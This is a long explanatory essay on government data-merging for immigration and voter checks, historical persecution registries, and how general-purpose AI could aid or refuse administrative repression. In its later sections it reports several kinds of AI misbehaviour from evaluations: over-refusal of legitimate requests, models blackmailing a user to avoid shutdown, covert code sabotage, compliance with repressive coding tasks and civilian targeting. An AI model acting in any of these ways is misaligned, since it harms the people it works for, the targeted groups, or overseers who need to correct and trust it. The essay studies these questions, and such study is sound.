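The law protected tax records best, because Congress had written detailed rules for them after Richard Nixon tried to use tax audits against his opponents. Investigators must give the name and address of the person they are asking about, but ICE largely wanted the tax office to supply the address. ICE asked about 1.28 million people in the summer of 2025 and received about 47,000 addresses. The rule did not stop the transfer, but it gave the judge a clear standard, and the judge later found that the tax office had broken the law more than 42,000 times by answering requests that lacked a proper address.

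The Medicaid ruling, by contrast, allowed immigration officers to have basic details because the law of 1952, which predates Medicaid, is broad. These details included addresses that people without legal status had given to get emergency care.

ICE combines data from several sources in software built by Palantir. In April 2025 it awarded Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform for choosing whom to deport and tracking who has left. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows potential targets on a map, provides a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. ELITE's data sources reportedly included the health department. An officer can use the map to choose a neighbourhood and the files to choose a home within it. In 1942 this required the Census Bureau's block maps and a separate registration.

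Sharma (2026) argues in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch* that automated immigration enforcement avoids institutional accountability and that nobody can simply switch it off. Judges have cut off some of the data, which is a form of accountability. But a court usually considers one data source at a time, and a platform with many sources can keep running without one of them.

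### A citizenship check for almost everyone

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has long run SAVE, a service other agencies use to check whether an immigrant qualifies for a benefit or licence. Officials could look up only one person at a time, normally by an immigration number, so they could not look up most citizens born in the United States.

On 25 March 2025 Trump ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of their voters. The department and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new system a week later. A state can now upload a spreadsheet of voters' names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. The system checks the list against the Social Security master file and retrieves each voter's citizenship code, place of birth and any record of death. If the code suggests a non-citizen and an immigration number is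 available, the system searches other federal files. If the system does not confirm that a voter is a citizen, the state is supposed to ask that person for proof.

The weak point is the citizenship code, which can be out of date because immigrants who get a Social Security number and later become citizens don't have to tell the agency until they need a new card or claim a benefit. The League of Women Voters, which brought the lawsuit, says the data are also incomplete for citizens born before 1981.

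The government argued that immigration law authorised the system. Judge Sooknanan ruled on 22 June 2026 that the system violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records. DHS staff had written in July 2025 that the system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. The two agencies published the required notices only in the autumn, after the plaintiffs sued, and put the new system into effect before anyone could comment. Their new routine uses allowed them to exchange exactly the data they were already exchanging.

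The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Motion to Dismiss* (2026) also argued that nobody could enforce the Privacy Act through the general law on challenging agency decisions. The judge disagreed. If higher courts side with the government, people will mostly have to sue individually for damages or corrections, and no plaintiff will be able to use the Privacy Act to get a whole unlawful system shut down.

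The ruling came 13 months after the launch and was in effect for three months. On 25 September the Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), put the ruling on hold until the appeals are over, with three justices dissenting. By then, states had run at least 67 million registrations through the system, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). The system was still available to states at the end of November. Because federal law bars most systematic purges in the 90 days before an election, the order probably had little effect on the vote that November.

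### The voter rolls

The check on voters is optional for most states, so the Justice Department has tried to get the voter rolls itself. It has demanded full copies that include driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers, as the ACLU describes. The department says federal voting laws entitle it to them. By September 2026 it had sued 30 states and the District of Columbia.

Raw Story's *Judges keep slamming Trump’s voter data grab* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Justice Department had 26 losses and no wins in its lawsuits for state voter rolls. That month a judge in Washington struck down the department's policy of collecting unredacted rolls to compare with immigration databases, holding that the laws it cited were meant to protect the right to vote, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. The states were a stronger barrier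 here than the Privacy Act because they held the records and could refuse to hand them over, though some Republican-led states had given theirs up willingly.

In March 2026 Trump also ordered DHS to compile lists of confirmed citizens in every state from federal records. States sued, but in August the Supreme Court called this part of the order an internal directive that required nothing of anyone outside the executive branch, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) reports. A separate suit over the lists, by the privacy group EPIC, was still open in November, according to Democracy Docket's *The midterms are over, but Trump’s legal assault on voting continues*.

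DHS has compared publicly available voter data with its own records of people in the country illegally. A spokesperson called this "an easy step to secure our elections", according to ABC News' *Immigrant rights group seeks to block use of federal databases* (2026). As with the Arab American tables, confidentiality rules did not prevent this because the data were already public.

### The case for merging, and the case against

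Supporters of the merging make a serious argument that it would reduce fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Agencies that can't see each other's files pay people who are dead, or make the same payment twice. When the Treasury gained access to Social Security's full list of deaths, it prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in five months. Duplicated records also burden honest people, who have to prove the same facts to several offices.

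The administration adds that it is enforcing laws that Congress passed. Non-citizens may not vote in federal elections, and the administration argues that states should be able to check a voter's citizenship with the agency that has that information. It can defend the use of tax and health data by pointing out that many of the people ICE is seeking have already had a hearing and been ordered to leave.

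Critics answer that these aims do not require one linked system. The Treasury's check on deaths supports their point, because Congress authorised that particular match for a stated purpose. They also argue that if records can be used to deport people, those people will stop filing taxes or seeing doctors, which would cost money and spread disease. The incentive to do so is obvious, though it is hard to measure how many people have.

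The argument over voters depends heavily on errors, because the rarer a problem is, the larger the share of flagged people who are flagged by mistake. The Washington Times (2026) reported that after the June ruling, DHS general counsel James Percival mocked the left for fighting so hard against solving problems it insists do not exist. But suppose a state has a million registered voters, of whom 100 are not citizens, and a system finds 90 of them while wrongly flagging one citizen in 10,000. It would flag about 100 citizens, more than the 90 non-citizens it found.

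Officials in Travis County, Texas, looked into 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged as possible noncitizens and found that at least 10 percent, and probably up to 21 percent, were citizens. Evidence before Judge Sooknanan put the share at a quarter. A check with that error rate could be acceptable if it only led officials to review each file carefully. In practice, officials cancelled the registrations of some citizens who did not answer a letter asking for proof of citizenship.

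The administration has a good case for using particular data matches, with rules attached, to detect payment fraud. Its case for the voter system is much weaker, because non-citizens rarely vote and the agencies ignored their own staff's warnings for so long.

### How far the historical comparisons go

Schwartz and Trujillo compare the merging of data to the enemies lists and spying on activists of the McCarthy and Watergate eras, which prompted Congress to pass the Privacy Act. The comparison fits DOGE's dealings with the political group fairly well. It fits the tax transfers less well, because ICE chose people by immigration status rather than politics.

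Other critics point to the internment of Japanese Americans. The closest similarity is the broken promise of confidentiality, which the tax office had made for decades while encouraging immigrants without legal status to file returns. But the differences are large. The internment applied to a whole population, including citizens, without individual hearings. Immigration law applies to people individually and gives most of them some chance to contest removal, even if officers make mistakes or treat a person's appearance as grounds for suspicion. In 2025, judges also intervened within months.

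Comparisons with the registers of occupied Europe are the weakest, because the occupiers' purpose was murder. They help only in judging how much records add to a state's ability to find people. ICE wanted current addresses from the tax office and Medicaid, and these were probably also the main thing the Dutch register provided. But ICE could already search driver's licence records in many states and buy addresses from data brokers, so the transfers probably led to fewer additional arrests than one would expect from the size of the files.

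The new SAVE matters more for what a later government could do with it. It does not record religion or ethnicity, but the Social Security file behind it lists a place of birth for most people, which can stand in for national origin among immigrants. The government has had that information for decades, but since May 2025 the file has been connected to the department that carries out deportations, and officials can search it with a list of names.

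## General-purpose AI in government offices: which historical obstacles it removes

The Dutch risk model and the American citizenship check each did a narrow job, and someone had to rebuild the citizenship check before states could run whole voter rolls through it. A general-purpose AI model can summarise a file, write code or draft a letter whenever an official asks. If the office's aims change, the official only has to give it different instructions.

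### How widely governments use it

The American military has the most users. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day. At the start of 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Staff have also built some 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than Harper's total, though both figures came from senior officials within days of each other, so the totals are rough.

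American civilian agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That count covers every kind of AI, and only about half of the uses had reached a pilot or full operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). At least 102 used Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. Common tasks include summarising documents, finding patterns in data and answering the public's questions. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 54 percent of the Justice Department's uses and 36 percent of the Department of Homeland Security's supported law enforcement, while about half of the Social Security Administration's helped process benefits or deliver services.

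In May 2026, Japan began a trial of its government AI system, Gennai, for about 180,000 officials in all ministries, according to AiSeek's *Government AI ‘Gennai’ launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026). Since October, officials have been able to use it to help draft ministers' answers to parliament. According to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), 31.2 percent of respondents to the first official survey said they rarely or never used Gennai, and the Digital Agency estimated that it saved each user about 1.83 hours a week.

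British officials reported smaller savings. In the typical organisation covered by the *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, 27 percent of staff thought AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 57 percent in the science and technology department but 22 percent in the tax office, which holds far more records about individuals. *Why we need a Scaling State*, by the think-tank writer Hill (2026), describes a separate 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants. Thirty percent used AI at work, and 59 percent of those users relied at least sometimes on tools their department had not supplied. A ministry's own rules and logs would not cover that use.

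Most of this is ordinary office work. Access is wide, but few officials seem to have changed how they work very much.

### Missing categories, mismatched files and scarce experts

A government that had never recorded religion or ethnicity used to need a new registration before it could act against a group. With a model, it could try to guess people's religion or ethnicity from a surname, a parent's birthplace, the language of a letter, or a request for leave on a religious holiday. Older software could match surnames against a list, but it was much worse at picking up a remark in a caseworker's notes. Leaving the question off the form therefore protects people less than it did when Seltzer and Anderson called it the ultimate safeguard.

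How well a model could infer group membership from existing records depends on the group. Surnames alone would have identified most Japanese American families in 1942. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi shared a language and a religion, so a model would have had far less information to use. It also could not have worked out from the tax file of a baptised German with a German surname that three of the person's grandparents were Jewish, so officials would still have needed church records. A government could avoid needing such records by treating the model's guess as the definition of the group, much as South African officials relied on a person's appearance.

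Matching people across files is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, but general-purpose AI is only part of the reason. Ordinary software can join two files that share an identity number. If they don't share one, it has to compare names, dates of birth and addresses. Two files of 10 million people each produce 100 trillion possible pairs, far too many for a language model to check. Statisticians have long used software that first narrows these down, for example to pairs with the same birth year and similar surnames.

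A model can help with the remaining doubtful pairs of records. Two clerks may have transliterated the same Arabic name differently, or one file may have a woman's maiden name and the other her married name. A model could link the woman's files using a letter that mentions her wedding. Many of the people René Carmille's office had to trace in wartime France had no identity number, and this kind of matching slowed such work.

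In 1942 the American army borrowed Calvert Dedrick from the Census Bureau because it needed someone who understood census tables. An AI model can now explain the codes in a table, write a program that counts people by city block, and draft a registration form. An officer with no statistical training could do much of the work with this help, so it would matter less if the statistical office refused to lend its experts.

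A general-purpose AI model cannot supply information that nobody has written down, such as a registrar's knowledge that the card index misses lodgers, or a current address that no file contains. In 1941, out-of-date addresses on the census cards were a bigger problem for the Gestapo than any lack of expertise.

### Ten million files

The saving is largest for paper files that no one has read. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has 10 million personal files, none with a field that records membership of the target group. If a clerk takes ten minutes to read a file of about 3,000 words and decide whether the person belongs to the group, reading them all takes 1.67 million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work. At $50,000 a year per clerk, that costs $50 million.

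Suppliers charge for models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a file of this length has about 4,000 tokens. If a small commercial model costs $0.30 per million tokens and a large one $5, reading all 40 billion tokens costs between $12,000 and $200,000. Short answers add little to the cost, but asking the model to reason at length about each file could multiply it several times. At 10 million tokens a minute, reading the files takes just under three days.

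Paper files would first need scanning. If a clerk can unpack, scan and repack one file a minute, scanning takes 100 clerk-years.

| Method | Clerk-years | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks read every file | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Model, files on paper | 100 | $5 million |
| Model, files already digital | Almost none | Up to $200,000 |

Even if these prices are wrong by a factor of ten, a search that once needed a large budget and a year's notice would cost less than many routine office contracts. Much of the difference comes from digitisation, so an archive that stays on paper is still partly protected from such searches.

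The results would be poor, however. Suppose that 1 percent of the 10 million people, or 100,000, belong to the group, and that the model is right 95 percent of the time for members and non-members alike. It flags 95,000 members and misses 5,000. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9.9 million people, or 495,000, so about five out of six people on the list do not belong to the group.

A government that wanted a more accurate list could have clerks read the 590,000 flagged files. At ten minutes each, this would take 59 clerk-years, and the model would still have saved about 94 percent of the reading. Officials could instead check the list against a separate source. If that source is also right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the list would shrink to 90,250 members and 24,750 others. Running a second model over the same files would help much less,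 because a misleading surname would probably cause both models to make the same mistake.

These errors protect the target group only if the government cares about making them. A government that depends on majority support would have a reason to care, because it would be threatening nearly half a million people outside the group. But it could also send everyone on the list a letter demanding proof that they do not belong to the group, as South Africa's pass laws made black people prove their right to be in a city. The 495,000 people wrongly listed would then bear most of the burden of the model's mistakes.

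### The "many hands" argument

The clerks in this example would have had to agree to the work, or at least obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and civil servants, and that this need has been an important check on them. If AI systems can do that work, a leader could use loyal systems in place of people who might refuse.

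Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It observes that illegitimate seizures of power have "historically needed many human hands". The company wants Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks. How often models actually refuse has to be measured by experiment.

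Both documents are mainly about people seizing power they do not yet have. A government that persecutes a minority usually already controls the police and the payroll, and can dismiss an official who refuses. So the argument about refusal, at least, is weaker for persecution than for coups.

Suppose an operation needs 1,000 officials, each with a 1 percent chance of refusing. About ten will refuse. If nobody else can do their jobs, the operation stops, but if their managers can replace them, it is delayed by perhaps a few days.

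Leaks differ from refusals because a single leak can be enough to warn the victims. If each of the 1,000 officials has a 1 percent chance of warning them, and the officials decide independently, at least one almost certainly will. With ten officials and a model, the chance of a warning falls to about 10 percent. In Paris in July 1942, warnings that leaked before the round-up helped many people escape. Replacing clerks with AI could therefore do more damage by keeping a plan secret than by removing people who would have refused to take part.

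### Who refused, and what it achieved

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) shows how few people may refuse a government's orders, even orders to murder. Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men that served in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the village of Józefów. Trapp offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward.

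More men dropped out or slipped away once the shooting began. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided killing. The others shot about 1,500 people. Browning also found no documented case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians, so fear of execution cannot explain why so many took part.

The men's reluctance did affect later operations. Commanders gave more of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, and used the battalion more for clearing ghettos and guarding deportations, which the men found easier to bear. This supports part of the many-hands argument, since the commanders were already looking for substitutes for unwilling people, but it also suggests that they could find substitutes without AI.

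Officials with desk jobs were often more willing than the policemen. Seltzer and Anderson compare the professional zeal of men like Jacob Lentz in the Netherlands and Richard Korherr, Himmler's statistician, with a finding that some German medical scientists taught "racial hygiene" without fully believing in Nazi racism, because they welcomed the chance to turn their research into policy. Such people saw a new system as an opportunity. An AI model that only followed orders might be less dangerous than Lentz, who went beyond his.

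A problem with using these cases against the many-hands argument, though, is that Seltzer and Anderson studied only abuses that governments carried out or attempted. If a minister drops a plan because staff would refuse to carry it out, there may be no atrocity for historians to study. Refusal could therefore have prevented more harm than the record shows.

Some people refused openly. In June 1942 the mayors of greater Brussels refused to distribute yellow stars to the city's Jews, so the Germans had to arrange the distribution themselves. That October a French train driver, Léon Bronchart, refused to drive a train of political prisoners from Montauban. The railway punished him, and people remember the case largely because it was unusual.

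Railway workers had much more power when they acted together. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers, enough to disrupt the railways, went on strike at the request of their government in exile to support an Allied offensive. But the last deportation train had left Westerbork a few days earlier, and nobody with authority over the workers had called a strike to stop the deportations.

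People with political influence achieved more by refusing. In March 1943 Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of Bulgaria's parliament, learned of a secret plan to deport Jews from the country. He and other politicians forced the government to halt it, and 42 fellow members of parliament signed his protest. Nearly all of the roughly 48,000 Jews in Bulgaria's pre-war territory survived. The same government had more than 11,000 Jews deported from territories it occupied in Greece and Yugoslavia, where they had no such defenders.

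In Rwanda, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare, largely prevented massacres there for nearly two weeks in April 1994, which gave some people time to flee. The government then dismissed him, and the killing spread quickly. Habyalimana was later killed.

These examples suggest that a clerk's refusal was usually a weak check, while refusal by a parliament, an allied government or a whole workforce could be a strong one. AI can most easily replace the clerk. It cannot give a minister another party's votes in parliament, and it doesn't yet replace the police who make arrests or the guards on trains. Even Xinjiang's police platform depended on officials visiting people's homes.

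For persecution, losing clerks who might have objected seems to matter less than losing the delay and publicity that came with employing so many of them. The many-hands argument would become much stronger if machines could also do the physical work.

### Evidence of abuse, and slow institutions

The same ability to read files in bulk can help investigators of atrocities, since prosecutors also use population records as evidence. By the earlier calculation, they could search a leaked archive of 10 million files for a few hundred thousand dollars at most. A model could also help someone wrongly flagged to write an appeal. This would have been valuable in South Africa, where few people could afford a lawyer.

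This help would often come too late. The government has its files from the beginning, but investigators must wait until someone leaks or captures them. An appeal also needs an independent body to hear it. AI could make an atrocity easier to punish afterwards, and perhaps deter a few cautious officials, but it would be much less useful for stopping one already under way.

Others expect institutions to limit what AI can do for a government, whatever its aims. Hill, who wants officials to use more AI, says governments are slow to follow the private sector and compares AI to electric motors. American factories could buy motors in the 1880s but benefited little until the 1920s, because they first used them to turn the same central shaft that steam engines had turned. The large gains came when managers rearranged the whole factory. Similarly, a ministry may give everyone a model and still keep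 its old forms, separate databases and approval procedures.

The British and Japanese surveys fit this account, since the time savings they report are mostly small. The Pentagon is a partial counterexample. It got 1.7 million people to try its platform in less than a year, which suggests that staff can take up AI quickly when their leaders push for it. Trying a model is very different from reorganising an office around one, but the ten-million-file search would require little reorganisation, because a small team with access to the files could run it while the rest of the ministry worked as before.

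Institutional limits are also uneven. Sania and colleagues found that centralised AI systems under executive control often escape formal oversight, particularly in the military and security services. The American inventory has a similar gap. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their uses of AI, and other agencies may omit uses that concern national security.

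## Whether AI models refuse to take part

Clerks occasionally refuse to take part, and replacing them with an AI model removes those refusals unless the model refuses too. Developers train their models to turn down some requests, and several have published rules about which ones. Tests since 2025 show that the strictest models nearly always refuse when someone openly describes a plan for repression. Models have refused much less reliably when asked to do a routine piece of work for a repressive system, which is the kind of work most officials in the historical cases were given.

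### What the developers' rules ask

Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude, without exception, from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. To judge legitimacy, Claude should ask whether those seeking power are using a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A government that persecutes a minority may have won an election and so pass the first test. Claude would then have to rely on the constitution's general guidance about weighing harms, which leaves more to its judgment.

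OpenAI's Model Spec deals with persecution more directly. Its late 2025 version lists genocide, crimes against humanity, persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. That should keep a model from acting on its own against the people in charge, but it helps little if those people are the persecutors. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

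Davidson (2026) points out in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* that legal orders can also "produce intolerable outcomes". The US Census Bureau's release of Japanese Americans' names in 1943 was lawful, so a model following the simpler rule of refusing only illegal orders would have released the names. Anthropic tells Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on a law requiring them. This guidance covers such cases better, but it leaves more for the model to decide.

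### Refusing without sabotage

A model that refuses openly tells its operators that it won't do the task. They remain free to give the work to someone else, retrain the model or shut it down. Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to be able to refuse openly, but forbid them to pretend to comply while secretly spoiling the work, to lie to their operators or to try to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious objector, who declines to take part without trying to control what happens next.

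In the past, hidden resistance often worked better than open refusal. Clerks at Westerbork told prisoners to get rid of marked papers, and staff in The Hague secretly altered records so that false identity cards would pass. If they had refused openly, their superiors would have replaced them. Developers still have good reason to rule out sabotage by AI models. A model that secretly ruined the work of people it judged wicked would also do so when its judgment was wrong, and copies of the same model are used in hospitals and tax offices. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models sabotaged code, and earlier tests in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

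The same rules also forbid models to warn victims. Both companies tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, and Lynch and colleagues count coaching whistleblowers among the failures they found. A model that followed its rules perfectly might decline to compile a deportation list, but it would not warn the people on it. This is a real loss, because leaks before the Paris round-up of July 1942 helped many people escape. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) identifies leaking as one of the habits that make human subordinates a problem for dictators.

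A model's refusal could have more effect than a clerk's, because copies of a model behave much alike. If one copy reliably refuses a task, nearly all of them will, which is closer to a strike by a whole workforce than to one person's refusal. However, the Germans could not easily replace the Dutch railway workers who went on strike in 1944, and a ministry may be able to switch to another supplier's model within days.

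### Blunt requests

In *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) put 585 harmful political requests to eight models. They based many of the requests on historical events, and some requests were about planning the logistics of internment. They used a separate program to check whether each answer complied with the request.

| Model | Surveillance requests fulfilled | Human-rights violations | War crimes |
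| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 9% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 28% | 30% |

All eight models, including the three not shown here, helped more often with surveillance than with human-rights violations or war crimes, probably because surveillance has more legitimate uses and so requests for it look less alarming. But persecutors usually have to find people before they can intern or kill them, and administrative records contributed most to finding them. The models therefore refused less often when asked to do the part of persecution that an office would be most likely to give them.

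The political scientist Andrew Hall tested five newer models in March 2026 for *The Dictatorship Eval*. His 138 scenarios drew on the methods of past authoritarian governments and had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to coding tasks. Other AI models graded each response from 1 to 5, with no model grading itself, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of the blunt requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. For example, DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

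ChatGPT did much worse in a study of its public website between March and May 2026. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that it gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plain-language requests about surveillance. One request was for the technical specifications of a hidden audio network in an apartment. Much of the difference may be because some of the other requests, such as facial recognition across several cameras, could have been ordinary technical work, whereas Hall's blunt requests made the repressive purpose obvious. Hussain also developed the requests partly by trying them out on ChatGPT to collect a range of harmful answers, so 60 percent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. But Hussain read every answer and found that ChatGPT sometimes said it would not help and then supplied working code or detailed instructions.

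A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises tyranny. *PowerBench* (2026) compared how 24 models responded to requests that would shift power from one party to another. The models refused outright power grabs most often, and refused more when a whole society would lose power. But the models that refused these requests most also tended to refuse the harmless comparison requests most, so such tests partly measure general caution. The effect of scale is also slightly worrying for minorities, since a model may be less likely to refuse a plan to strip a small group of its rights than a plan to subjugate a country.

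Models' stated opinions are another kind of evidence. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages for a total of 1,152. Eleven models from 2025 or earlier responded, and the researchers rated each response from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as work and education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They were also more accepting in natural disasters than in civil unrest, and more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme case was GPT-3.5, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

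Rwanda's governments after independence restricted Tutsi access to school places and jobs long before the genocide, so models' tolerance of limits on these rights is not reassuring. But the limits in Samway and colleagues' scenarios applied to "people" in general and never singled out a minority. Endorsing a policy is also different from helping to carry it out, so a model could approve of a curfew after an earthquake and still refuse to compile a list of Muslims.

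### Routine work for a repressive system

At the hardest level of the Dictatorship Eval, Hall asked for small changes to programs whose code made their repressive purpose plain. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social-credit database without questioning what the database was for, and it improved a system that flagged criticism of government officials. Claude Opus 4.6 did one such task while warning of "a significant concern". In a rare refusal, it declined to improve a program for identifying political dissidents.

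This result matters more than the refusals of blunt requests, because administrative persecution consists mostly of small tasks that look harmless. The officials who scheduled deportation trains had to find carriages and a free slot on the line. The typists whom the Jewish Council lent to Jacob Lentz's office in The Hague copied forms onto cards. A programmer who maintained a police platform like Xinjiang's would spend most days fixing bugs, and would have no reason to mention a plan to intern a million people when asking an AI model for help.

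Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool looked for human-rights demonstrations so that its users could report on them to the Chinese authorities. ChatGPT had apparently helped with the debugging until OpenAI closed the accounts.

A clerk who has worked in an office for months usually knows what the office does, whereas a model may see only the files for a single task and keep no memory of it afterwards. This makes the model's failure easier to excuse, but in Hall's tests the purpose was in the code. Hall's conclusion that models "currently cannot evaluate the systems they contribute to" seems too strong, given that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed and objected. The models of March 2026 perhaps had the ability but seldom used it when the request itself looked ordinary.

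Occasional refusals would not stop a government from building a system to find a target group. Suppose the work takes 200 programming tasks and the model refuses one in ten. The government's own programmers then have to do 20 tasks instead of 200. To protect anyone, a model would have to recognise the project early and refuse nearly everything connected with it.

Newer models appear to do better, though the evidence is second-hand. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the results for 20 models from the test's public leaderboard on 20 July 2026. By then the test had 103 new scenarios and nine levels. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91.3 percent of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.4 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7 percent. Kimi K3, which is Chinese like DeepSeek, resisted 90.3 percent, so the developer's country is a poor predictor of whether a model will resist.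 The copy is not wholly reliable, since it includes contradictory claims that Llama 4 Maverick resisted nothing and that it refused every direct request.

One of the new levels, the closest in the test to a clerk's experience, is a series of coding requests whose harm emerges gradually. Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 scenarios, and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 in one of 21. But Opus 4.6, which had complied with nearly all the coding tasks in March, resisted in 71 percent of these. Since the model was the same, the improvement must have come from the scenarios, perhaps because a series of requests gives a model more chances to detect the harm. Much of the apparent progress since March could also come from the change in scenarios.

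Anthropic has adopted the test. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that the company uses it to train and evaluate models under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved on it. In its *System Card* (2026) for that model, Anthropic says the evaluations in its alignment assessment don't reuse prompts from training. Perhaps Hall misunderstood, or perhaps Anthropic trains on different scenarios of the same kind. The difference matters because a model trained on similar scenarios may do well on the test and still fail to recognise the purpose of an unfamiliar system.

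Later models are not always stricter. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, that model cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 and was more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. Better checking would not solve the problem in a ministry, where such claims would often be true because someone had authorised the official to make the list.

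*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November by the AI testing company Vals AI, gives a more recent example from warfare. The company reported that models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and that they often targeted civilians. When Kimi K3.1 Pro received an image of the aftermath that showed people lying on the ground, it reasoned that it "must not overthink safety" and again reported a human below. As in Hall's coding tasks, each step called for a short, technical answer.

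### When the victim asks for help

Models also refuse people who want to escape an unjust rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 versions of models from seven families on 1,290 requests for help in breaking rules. In most of the requests, the rule did not deserve obedience, for instance because an illegitimate authority had imposed it or officials were enforcing it unfairly. The researchers discarded cases in which a moderate, impartial person would need persuading that the rule was unjust. The models still refused 75.4 percent of the requests to get round such rules. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule, but this often made no difference to whether they helped. When a journalist working under authoritarian censorship asked for help, one model gave useful advice, while another refused the same request.

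Only about a tenth of the cases concerned national governments, and many of the rest were about employers, landlords and schools, so the refusal rate could be quite different for persecution. But members of a target group would need to make this kind of request. They might ask how to avoid registering, travel without a permit, or keep a grandparent's religion off a form. Pattison and colleagues also excluded cases that required forgery, because forgery gives a model a separate reason to refuse, but forged cards helped keep people alive in the occupied Netherlands.

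Someone hiding from the police has to explain which rule they want to break, while the ministry's programmer only has to report a bug. The same model might therefore refuse the fugitive and help the police. Developers have a reason to make models cautious, since a model can't check anyone's story and many people who call a rule unjust just want to avoid a tax or a fine.

Some refusals also match limits that a government might set. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than a foreign or fictional place. Their refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, even for peaceful rallies in the government's favour. The Oversight Board,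 which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models to produce critical flyers and poems about different governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, it warned that products built on many major models could be unintentionally spreading governments' limits on speech. A group organising to warn its neighbours could face the same refusals.

### Whether models should judge governments at all

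Hall sets out both sides of the dispute. Supporters of refusal argue that as models do more of a state's work, their values will matter as much as those of the officials they replace, and that a model without values would serve whoever holds office. Opponents reply that people should decide what a tool does, and that a model often lacks the context to judge a request. A request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" might come from a city that wants more people at its public meetings or from a police state. They also object that refusals let private companies overrule elected governments. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's contract limits, accusing the company of seeking a veto over how the armed forces operate.

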